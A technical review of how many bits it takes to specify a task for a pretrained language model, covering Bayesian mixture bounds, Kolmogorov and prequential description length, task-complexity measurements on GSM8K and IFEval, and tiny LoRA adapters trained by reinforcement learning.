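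These theorems show that a prompt can in principle supply a task that the weights don't contain, but not that a short text prompt can do so for a particular base model, or that training would find the soft prompts they describe. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey of this work, cautions that the guarantees for trained prefixes don't imply that such prefixes can be learned in practice.

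### What changing the weights adds

In the coin experiments, full weight tuning and LoRA both made the pretrained transformer optimal for the mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, and it stayed optimal beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. In Bayesian terms, a text prompt can only update the old prior on evidence, while weight tuning can replace the prior. The new prior can have two separate peaks, which no sequence of flips would have produced from the old one.

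Weight tuning can also change what attention heads attend to, as it did when the sorting network learned descending order. The change can be small, and one can also measure its size in bits. But it applies to every later input, so the model may get worse at its original tasks unless its developers keep the old weights. Genewein and colleagues add that weight tuning sometimes generalises worse than learning from the prompt, so it isn't always the better choice for a task that a prompt can reach.

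## How is the description length of a task defined?

The number of bits needed to specify a task depends on who receives them. For someone who speaks English and French, "Translate into French" is a complete description. Someone who speaks only English would also need a French dictionary and grammar, which take up millions of bits. The receiver here is usually a pretrained model. One way to define a task's description length is to treat the model as a mixture of tasks and count the bits needed to single out one of them. Another is to measure the length of the shortest program that makes the model do the task.

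### The cost of not knowing the task

The ideal predictor $\xi$ averages the predictions of all the tasks in the mixture, weighted by their priors. Compare it with a specialist, a predictor that already knows the task is $\tau$ and gives a text $x$ the probability $P(x \mid \tau)$. One of the terms that add up to $\xi(x)$ is $P(\tau)P(x \mid \tau)$, and none of the others is negative, so

$$\xi(x) \ge P(\tau)\,P(x \mid \tau)$$

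$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 P(x \mid \tau) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\tau)}$$

The second line is the negative logarithm of the first. This bound is a standard property of Bayesian mixtures. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) uses such mixtures as the ideal for trained networks. If a million tasks are equally common, the mixture's total loss on text from any of them is at most 20 bits higher than the specialist's, however long the text. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.02 bits per token. Twenty bits are also enough to identify one task in a list of a million, so inferring the task from the text takes no more bits than stating it first.

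The bound doesn't cover tasks with a prior of zero, and any particular coin has a prior of zero if its bias can be anything from 0 to 1. A predictor for such coins has to estimate the bias, and its total excess loss after $n$ flips is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. The $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ term is the number of bits needed to specify the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the most precise estimate that $n$ flips allow. If only two coins are possible and both are equally likely, the total excess loss is at most 1 bit, however many flips there are. This difference explains the saving that Feder and Urbanke measured for their network with the narrower prior.

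### The cost of a prompt

A prompt $s$ has a cost too, $\log_2 1/\xi(s)$, which is the predictor's own log loss on the prompt. Because $P(s \mid \tau)$ can't exceed 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\tau \mid s) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P(s \mid \tau)}{\xi(s)} \le \frac{P(\tau)}{\xi(s)}$$

To bring the posterior close to 1, the prompt must therefore contain at least about $\log_2 1/P(\tau)$ bits of information. For a task with a prior of one in a million, that is 20 bits. No prompt with a probability of 1/100 could raise this task's posterior above 1 in 10,000.

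Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule shows where the rest of a prompt's cost comes from:

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\xi(s)} = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\tau)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(s \mid \tau)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\tau \mid s)}$$

The last term is almost zero once the prompt has identified the task. The middle term covers details that the task leaves open, such as which film reviews appear in a list of labelled reviews. A prompt reaches the minimum only if the task makes its exact wording certain, which might be true of a fixed header at the top of every document. The bound applies to token prompts for an ideal predictor, but not to soft prompts, which have no probability under the mixture.

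*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves a related result for averages over many tasks. If a message can carry too few bits to tell the tasks apart, different tasks will sometimes produce the same message, and neither more data nor a larger model can remove the resulting error. In the paper's example, a patient's pain can have any severity from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. The best estimate is the middle of the reported range, which leaves an average squared error of 1/1200. This limit comes from the short scale rather than from language itself, since adding a second digit would reduce the error a hundredfold.

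### Three meanings of "bits"

The task invented earlier has a prior of 1/1024, and each demonstration adds 2.5 bits of evidence. If each demonstration has a log loss of 30 bits under the task and 32.5 bits under the other sources, a prompt with eight demonstrations has three different sizes in bits.

| Quantity | Meaning | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Bits needed to encode the prompt | 250 |
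| Evidence | Rise in the log odds on the task | 20 |
| Saving | Fall in log loss on the next answer | 2.5 |

The demonstrations take 240 bits and the prior takes 10. The reduction in bits comes from the demonstrated kind of answer, whose probability rises from about 12.5% to 70%.

Text that takes many bits to encode doesn't necessarily provide much evidence about the task. A hundred random digits take 332 bits and may reveal nothing about it. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) makes a similar distinction between how improbable an observation is and how much it changes beliefs. Bayesian surprise measures that change as the KL divergence between the prior and posterior. By that measure, the eight demonstrations supply only about 10 bits, because evidence that arrives after the task is nearly certain hardly changes the posterior.

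The saving depends on how people use the prompt. In one long document with all the answers filled in, the predictor would soon identify the task even without the prompt, so by the mixture bound the prompt can save at most 10 bits on average. But if every question starts from an empty context, the prompt saves 2.5 bits each time, or 2,500 bits over 1,000 questions.

Mixing up these quantities can lead to mistakes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that one yes-or-no label can rule out all but one of $m$ possible rules. This removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty, although the label's entropy is at most 1 bit. It can happen only if the label was improbable. Suppose only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes". A "yes" then takes 10 bits to encode, which is exactly enough to identify the rule, while a "no"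 eliminates just one rule. On average, the label supplies about 0.01 bits. This average is the mutual information between the label and the rule, and it can't exceed the label's entropy. The paper is therefore wrong to say that it can be as large as $\log_2 m$ even if the label's entropy is small.

### Kolmogorov complexity

For a real model, $\log_2 1/P(\tau)$ is unknown, but Kolmogorov complexity defines description length without a list of tasks or their priors. The complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A sequence of a million random coin flips almost always has complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short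 programs than possible sequences.

For a large dataset $D$ from a source $p$, the best description has two parts, as Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, explain:

$$K(D) = K(p) - \log_2 p(D)$$

The first part describes the source, and the second encodes the data using the source's probabilities. A thousand flips of a coin with 20% heads take about 722 bits in the second part. The first part needs about 5 bits to specify the bias precisely enough, plus the bits for the rest of the program.

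Describing a task with a program is closely related to giving it a prior probability. If no codeword is the beginning of another and each codeword of $L$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-L}$, the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as priors. A 20-bit description therefore corresponds to a prior of about one in a million. Conversely, any prior leads to a code that gives more probable tasks shorter codewords.

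In some mixtures, a prompt can itself be the program. In later work on prompt tuning, Genewein and colleagues construct an artificial mixture in which every document begins with a program and continues with text from the source that the program computes. Prompts made of samples from a source typically have to be much longer than such a program. Genewein and colleagues also consider a universal predictor, which mixes all computable sources. A long enough prompt can make this predictor approximate any of those sources, but whether a short prompt can do so efficiently is an open problem.

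### Prequential coding

A two-part description is awkward for a neural network, whose weights can take billions of bits to write down. Prequential coding avoids sending them. Donoway and colleagues explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who have the same inputs, the same starting model and the same training procedure. Only Alice has the labels. She encodes the first label using the model's current probabilities and sends it to Bob. Both then train on that label, so their models stay identical, and Alice encodes the next label using the updated model. By the end, Bob has all the labels and can reproduce the trained model, although Alice never sent a weight. The total length is

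$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ labels.

Elmoznino and colleagues show that the loss in next-token training has exactly this form. The network's fixed weights act as the training procedure, and its activations after each token act as the model learned so far. Minimising log loss over many texts therefore favours networks that learn quickly from context. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that such networks infer simple models that fit the data. However, they also found that trained networks can underfit and fail on new tasks.

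*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the prequential length into the loss the final model would have had on the same data and the excess over that loss. The excess estimates the description length of what the model learned. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, the excess over the specialist is exactly $\log_2 1/P(\tau)$ minus $\log_2 1/P(\tau \mid x)$. In the ten-bit example, this is about 5 bits after two demonstrations, 9 after four and almost exactly 10 after eight, so the total excess approaches the number of bits needed to name the task.

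For a trained network the argument is less direct, because the code encodes only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected excess is still an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, provided the network ends up fitting its training labels almost perfectly. They measure the excess relative to the final network's loss on the training labels, whereas Donoway and colleagues use its loss on new examples. If the labels are random, a network that memorises them has a large excess by the first measure but almost none by the second, because nothing it learned helps with new examples.

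The prequential length also depends on the order of the examples and on the training procedure, and a full description of the data must include that procedure. For a language model, the procedure includes billions of pretrained weights. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly speaking, the compressed size of a text should include the model's parameters. Leaving them out gives a conditional description length, which assumes the receiver already has the model.

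### Task complexity

A code for a dataset must reproduce every label, but someone using a model usually just wants good answers. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues therefore define a measure based on a target score. A task $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. In their example, the inputs are school mathematics problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is the average score of its outputs over the input distribution.

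The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score. The conditional complexity is the same quantity when the program may use a model's weights $\theta$, in which case it becomes $P_\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

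The difference is the information the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

A program that solves the mathematics problems without a model must contain whatever it needs to read English and plan a solution, but one that can use the model's weights may only have to show the model what to do. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program is 1 billion bits long without the weights and 5,000 bits long with them. The model then contains nearly 1 billion bits of information about the task.

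Access to the weights can't raise a task's complexity, because a program can ignore them. It can lower the complexity by at most about $K(\theta)$, because a program without access could include a compressed copy of the weights. Raising the target score can't lower the complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is the special case in which the task has no input and only one correct output.

These definitions make the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its abilities in pretraining, more precise. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity on their own, yet a pretrained model is adaptable to them with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as small or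 high, so they study how the score changes with program length.

Including the score in the definition helps with an earlier dispute, in which critics objected that fine-tuning on a few examples often doesn't bring a model to its best performance. Under the new definition, a short program might be enough for 70% accuracy on a task even if 90% requires a much longer one, so both sides could be right about the same model.

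### Turning a prompt, dataset or adapter into a program

A program can include anything that adapts a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider three kinds of Python program, each of which loads the pretrained model and adapts it using stored data.

| Means of adaptation | Stored data | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The compressed prompt | Decompresses the prompt and puts it before each input |
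| Dataset | Compressed training examples | Decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, then uses the updated model for the next batch |
| Adapter | The adapter's trained weights | Adds the adapter to the model |

The dataset program uses the same procedure as Alice and Bob. It can be much shorter than a list of the weights it produces, because it recreates them by training.

The programs compress text with arithmetic coding, which turns a model's probabilities into binary digits. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 1/2 and gets the part from 0 to 0.5, while "no" has a probability of 1/4 and gets the part from 0.5 to 0.75. If the first token is "no", the coder keeps only that part and divides it among the second tokens in the same way. If the second token has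 a probability of 1/2 and gets the first half, the remaining interval runs from 0.5 to 0.625. Its width is 1/8, which is the probability of the two-token text. All the numbers in this interval start with 0.100 in binary, so the text can be identified by the three digits 100, which matches its log loss of 3 bits.

Intervals rarely line up so neatly with binary digits, but *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that the code is still almost as short as possible. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) gives the overhead as less than 2 bits per message. The receiver recovers the text by repeating the same divisions, which requires the same model and context.

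Vergara-Browne and colleagues calculate length from the model's log loss on the prompt or training data, without running the coder. For a prompt, the stored data therefore takes $\log_2 1/\xi(s)$ bits, as defined above. For an adapter, they count 16 bits for each trained number. A rank-one LoRA correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, which take 131,072 bits. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many numbers to use and how precisely to store them, which can shorten the program.

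The description length doesn't include the work of finding the program. Even if someone tests every prompt in a fixed list of a million to find the best one, the choice conveys only about 20 bits, so an extensive search adds little information through the choice.

### Upper bounds and the reference machine

No algorithm can compute the complexity of every task. Testing programs from shortest to longest doesn't work in general, because some never stop and no general method can identify all of those. Any program that reaches the target score gives an upper bound on the complexity, but a shorter program may also reach it.

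The unconditional complexity $C(T_\delta)$ is even harder to estimate, because doing so requires finding a short program that does the task without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore can't measure $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ directly. Subtracting an upper bound on one complexity from an upper bound on the other wouldn't help, since the result could be too high or too low.

The definition also sets no limit on running time. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end of the game, although the search would never finish in practice. Perfect chess therefore has low complexity, so by this definition no model can contain much information about it, even one that saves an enormous amount of computation.

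Program length depends on the reference machine, the computer or language that runs the program. Switching machines changes any task's complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. The constant is the same for all tasks, but it could be larger than the length of a short prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python as the machine and don't count the code in its libraries. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by moving a whole program into a library, though they don't do so.

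Their scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, before any prompt, data or adapter is added. Program lengths measured this way are therefore too coarse to detect the 10 or 20 bits that might separate one familiar task from another.

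## How much does pretraining shorten the description of a task?

GSM8K is a benchmark of school math problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Without adaptation, the three base models tested in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU.

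The third model was SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters. For most of the experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the version of each model from the end of its first training stage, so Olmo 3 had not yet been trained on the instruction data its developers add in the second stage.

### What the short programs contain

Most of each program is code, since the Python script that runs a model with a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If both programs used prompts, as most of the shortest ones did, the compressed prompts took only 654 and 288 bits. A prompt can be longer than these figures suggest because the model used to compress it predicts its text well. At an assumed 2 bits per token, 654 bits would hold 327 tokens, enough for two or three worked problems.

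Higher scores required much longer programs. Small training sets gave the best results at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph from the ImageNet collection. The last 6 points took a program about 275 times as long, and even longer programs brought no substantial improvement. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey rules such as using only lower-case letters, all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores. That is a little over a megabyte, compared with about 24 terabytes of text in Olmo 3's first training stage.

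Storing training examples can take far less space than storing changes to the weights. SmolLM3 can compress the 395,000 mathematics examples to about 30 million bits. Earlier work had compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight, but for SmolLM3 that would take 3 billion bits, a hundred times as many. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried storing a few examples together with trained numbers that set how strongly each one counts, but this didn't make the programs shorter. They can't say whether their programs are already close to the minimum length or the method was poor.

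### Format and working

The prompt probably gets the model to write out its working and put the answer where the scoring software looks for it, since a few hundred bits can hardly teach arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model learns an answer format quickly, because a format contains little information, while learning to find the right answer can take much more data. They recommend scoring only the answer tokens when measuring what a model has learned.

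Writing out the working can make a large difference by itself. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Gemma-3 4B base model on the same GSM8K problems with solutions written in different ways, and varied the size of a LoRA adapter to find the fewest trained parameters that reached a fixed accuracy on the training problems.

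| Form of the solutions | Trained numbers needed | Test accuracy with full-size training |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 5,246 million | 14.9% |
| One or two sentences of explanation | 3.9 million | 59.0% |
| The same, with two irrelevant steps | 533 million | 50.1% |
| Unrestricted reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.1 million | 67.5% |
| Computer code, which is then run | 1.5 million | 62.8% |

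The number of trained values varied about 3,500-fold, even though the problems and final answers were the same throughout. An estimate of a task's description length therefore depends heavily on how the solutions are written out. Much of Olmo3-32B's jump to 72.2% may also have come from a prompt that made it show its working, although Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test this separately.

### Random, pretrained and post-trained weights

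Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same methods on networks with random weights and on pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models to find out what each phase of training contributes. The table gives the best scores for Olmo3-7B before post-training.

| Task | Random weights | Pretrained | Program length at the pretrained model's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.1% | 67.6% | 5 million bits |
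| IFEval | 26.6% | 68.5% | 25 million bits |

The random network's 26.6% on IFEval is weak evidence that it can follow instructions, because even nonsense can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas. On GSM8K it learned almost nothing from the training data, which shows that training on mathematics examples alone doesn't produce weights that work. A working program could still exist, because the longest programs store every weight of the network and could in principle store the pretrained weights.

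Pretraining made high scores possible, but not always with a short program. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept improving until the program reached 50 billion bits, about the size of all the model's weights. The shortest program that achieves the same score must be far smaller, though. If the training run is repeatable, a program could store the 30 million bits of compressed examples and train on them to recreate the same weights.

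After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. But the developers of both models had included training data for these two benchmarks in post-training, which may explain part of the effect. Olmo 3's post-training also used about 180 gigabytes of text, and whatever the model learned from it is now in the weights, so it is no longer included in the program length.

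### Counting trained numbers

Researchers had estimated the size of an adaptation from the number of trained values before anyone measured whole programs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted training to a small number of random directions in the space of all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(v)$$

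Here $\theta_0$ stands for the pretrained weights, $v$ is a short list of trained numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that maps $v$ to the full set of weights. A random seed can recreate $P$, so only the seed and $v$ need storing. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of $v$ that reaches 90% of the score from training all the weights.

For RoBERTa-Large, the intrinsic dimension was 207 for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and 774 for judging whether two questions are duplicates. At 16 bits per number, 207 numbers take 3,312 bits. For the smaller BERT-Base, the intrinsic dimensions on the same two tasks were 1,608 and 8,030. RoBERTa and BERT learn to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next token, so these results are only indirect evidence about the base models discussed here.

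Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six datasets every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily as pretraining went on. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining shortens the description of tasks the model has not yet been trained on. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, but the models compared also differed in how they were pretrained.

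A more recent paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, finds similarly small numbers. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that is at most 1,600 bits for up to half of the gap and tens or hundreds of thousands of bits for 95% of it. This increase resembles the steep rise in program length on GSM8K.

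The smallest well-known adaptation is in Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained 13 numbers, which take 26 bytes or 208 bits, and reached 91% on GSM8K. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a correction $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe its two strongest directions, the patterns of input it amplifies most. The $P_i$ are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which set how much of each random matrix to add. Several weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the number of trained values can fall to 13 or even 1.

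The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is post-trained, so the 208 bits come on top of what post-training had already added. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because it depends on the test set-up. In their main GSM8K experiment, Morris and colleagues report a starting score of 76% and a gain of 15 points. In a comparison that takes its baseline from another paper, the same model starts at 88.2%, and training 13 numbers on harder problems raised its GSM8K score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points.

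Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers gave about two thirds of that improvement. The paper's nearest comparison for a base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model's GSM8K score rose from 65.5% to 72.5% with 196 trained numbers, to 86.0% with 392 (6,272 bits), and to 90.2% with all the weights trained.

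The 208 bits also leave out the code for TinyLoRA and the random seed, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues count a script in their program lengths. By their method, the 13-number adapter would take thousands of bits, as a short prompt does.

### Why reinforcement learning needed smaller updates

Morris and colleagues trained the 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and training made solutions with the right final answer more probable. Reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 numbers and 95% with 120, while supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% and 84%. Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained numbers.

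Their explanation is that the two methods require a model to absorb different amounts of information. Supervised training lowers the log loss on every token of a worked solution, including its wording and layout, and the loss doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter for the answer. In the larger mathematics dataset used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, each example takes about 76 bits on average. An adapter that can hold only 208 bits may use much of that capacity to imitate style.

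In reinforcement learning, the reward for a solution is either 0 or 1, so it carries at most 1 bit. Four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times, give at most 90,000 bits of reward. The model wrote the solutions itself, so it doesn't have to learn anyone else's wording. Training repeatedly rewards features that lead to right answers, while the effects of accidental features of particular solutions tend to cancel out over many samples.

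Morris and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on solutions written by the model itself, and testing this would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of unfamiliar wording. But a later experiment fits their explanation. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters without gradients on ten models from four families, including base models. Their method tries values for the adapter's numbers, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next values. With up to four trained numbers, it matched or beat reinforcement learning. Both methods learn from whether the model's own answers are right, so the advantage over supervised training probably comes from that signal rather than from the details of the reinforcement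 learning algorithm.

### Had the models seen the tests?

If a model saw a benchmark's problems and answers in pretraining, a small adapter could be helping it recall them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 21.2%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, all three models' rates were 0%.

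Even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but they had little effect on a post-trained Llama model or made it worse. Much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the chat template, since the Qwen model already scored much higher without it. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model, and they took it beyond its original ceiling. So reinforcement learning does more than help Qwen models recall answers, but results on older benchmarks may exaggerate how much a tiny update can do.

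Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on similar examples. Their Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K, while a Llama model of the same size averaged 60%. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. The word-for-word test above used MATH-500, so it doesn't show how much of GSM8K Qwen had memorised.

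The adapter itself is too small to have memorised many answers. Suppose someone chooses an adapter of $b$ bits using $n$ independent problems that the underlying model has not seen. A standard bound then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy on new problems is at least

$$\text{training accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound works because only $2^b$ different adapters exist, so it is unlikely that any of them would do well on many problems by luck. With $b = 208$, $n = 7{,}500$ and $\delta = 0.05$, accuracy on new problems can be at most about 10 points lower than on the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives bounds from the same idea, using TinyLoRA adapters as small as a single number. These bounds don't help if the pretrained weights already contain the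 test problems.

### Measuring in examples instead of bits

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis usually count training examples. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples. Accuracy on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall.

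They also trained Llama-3 8B on two different sets of 1,000 examples. The model trained on LIMA examples, which were written to teach an assistant's style, solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems, while the model trained on examples from GSM8K's own training set solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers to the same problems 84.4% of the time. A judge that rewards style can therefore make an adaptation look complete when most of the answers are still wrong.

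The measured program lengths are consistent with both sides of this dispute, because a few thousand bits gave a large first improvement but reaching the best score required millions.

A model may need many training examples even for an ability it already has, because gradient descent may use each example inefficiently. But some tasks need many examples because they have many separate parts to cover. Donoway and colleagues describe such a task, in which each training example shows one part at random. With 100 equally common parts, seeing every part at least once takes about 519 examples on average, because the last few missing parts take a long time to turn up. A model that already knows the parts might need only one example to identify the task.

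*Bits That Count* tests this distinction using the excess description length that Donoway and colleagues defined. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large share of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tests covered several model families and tasks, from arithmetic to following instructions, and controlled experiments linked the difference to what the models had already learned.

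One can also measure prompts in training examples. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large in two ways. In one version, the model filled in a missing word in a prompt that described the task, such as "yes" or "no" after a question. In the other, the model had a new output layer and no description of the task. They then measured how many more or fewer training examples one version needed than the other to reach the same accuracy, averaged across accuracy levels.

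| Task | Examples the prompt was worth |
|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 3,506 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 752 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, smaller dataset (RTE) | 282 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | −424 |

MNLI has three possible labels, so 3,506 labels take at most about 5,600 bits. That is similar to the size of the short programs, but it measures how much data a prompt replaced, not how much information the prompt contains. On MNLI, most of the advantage remained when random first names replaced the meaningful answer words, so the layout of the prompt evidently helped the model even when the answers had no useful meaning at the start. On WiC, the model needed more data with the prompt than without it.

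### What the lengths leave out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count library code. Counting it would make every program longer, so no total could be as low as 4,358 bits. But the random, pretrained and post-trained versions of a model can all use the same libraries, so library code can't explain the differences between their program lengths.

The lengths also exclude the search for a program, so a small file doesn't mean that the adaptation took little compute. For very small adapters, however, the search can take little compute too. When Kulkarni and colleagues scored each model by its most probable answers, their method overtook the final accuracy of reinforcement learning after about 2,000 generated solutions on average, while reinforcement learning had used 101,000.

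A more serious gap is that nobody has measured how long the program would be without a pretrained model, though we can find an upper bound. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scores 76.0% on GSM8K without further training, according to Morris and colleagues, and its 3.1 billion weights take about 49 billion bits. A program that includes those weights would therefore beat Olmo3-32B's 72.2% with about 49 billion bits plus some code. This means that the information in Olmo3-32B's weights about doing this task at this score is at most about a tenth of the 512 billion or so bits they take.

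The true saving could be much smaller, because a shorter program that needs no model might exist. Such a program would have to interpret problems written in ordinary English, so it seems very unlikely to be only a few thousand bits long, but no one has proved a useful lower limit. The measurements show that several thousand bits are enough once the pretrained weights are available, but not how many bits pretraining saved.

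### Does a broader mixture shorten the description?

No published study seems to have tested whether broad pretraining makes tasks easier to specify. Such a test would pretrain similar models on mixtures with different numbers of tasks, then measure the shortest program that brings each model to the same score. The closest study is *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares balanced and imbalanced pretraining on artificial sentences generated from a set of rules. Fine-tuning worked better after imbalanced pretraining, and the paper varies the number of rules from 5 to 40 to check this result. It doesn't measure how many bits fine-tuning needed.

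The Bayesian account predicts that broadening the pretraining mixture would lengthen the descriptions of some tasks and shorten those of others. If all tasks are equally common, going from a thousand tasks to a million adds about 10 bits to the name of each original task. A task that only the broader mixture contains could be described by a name of about 20 bits instead of a whole procedure. This reduction might be large enough to measure with the methods of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, but the 10-bit increase would be too small.
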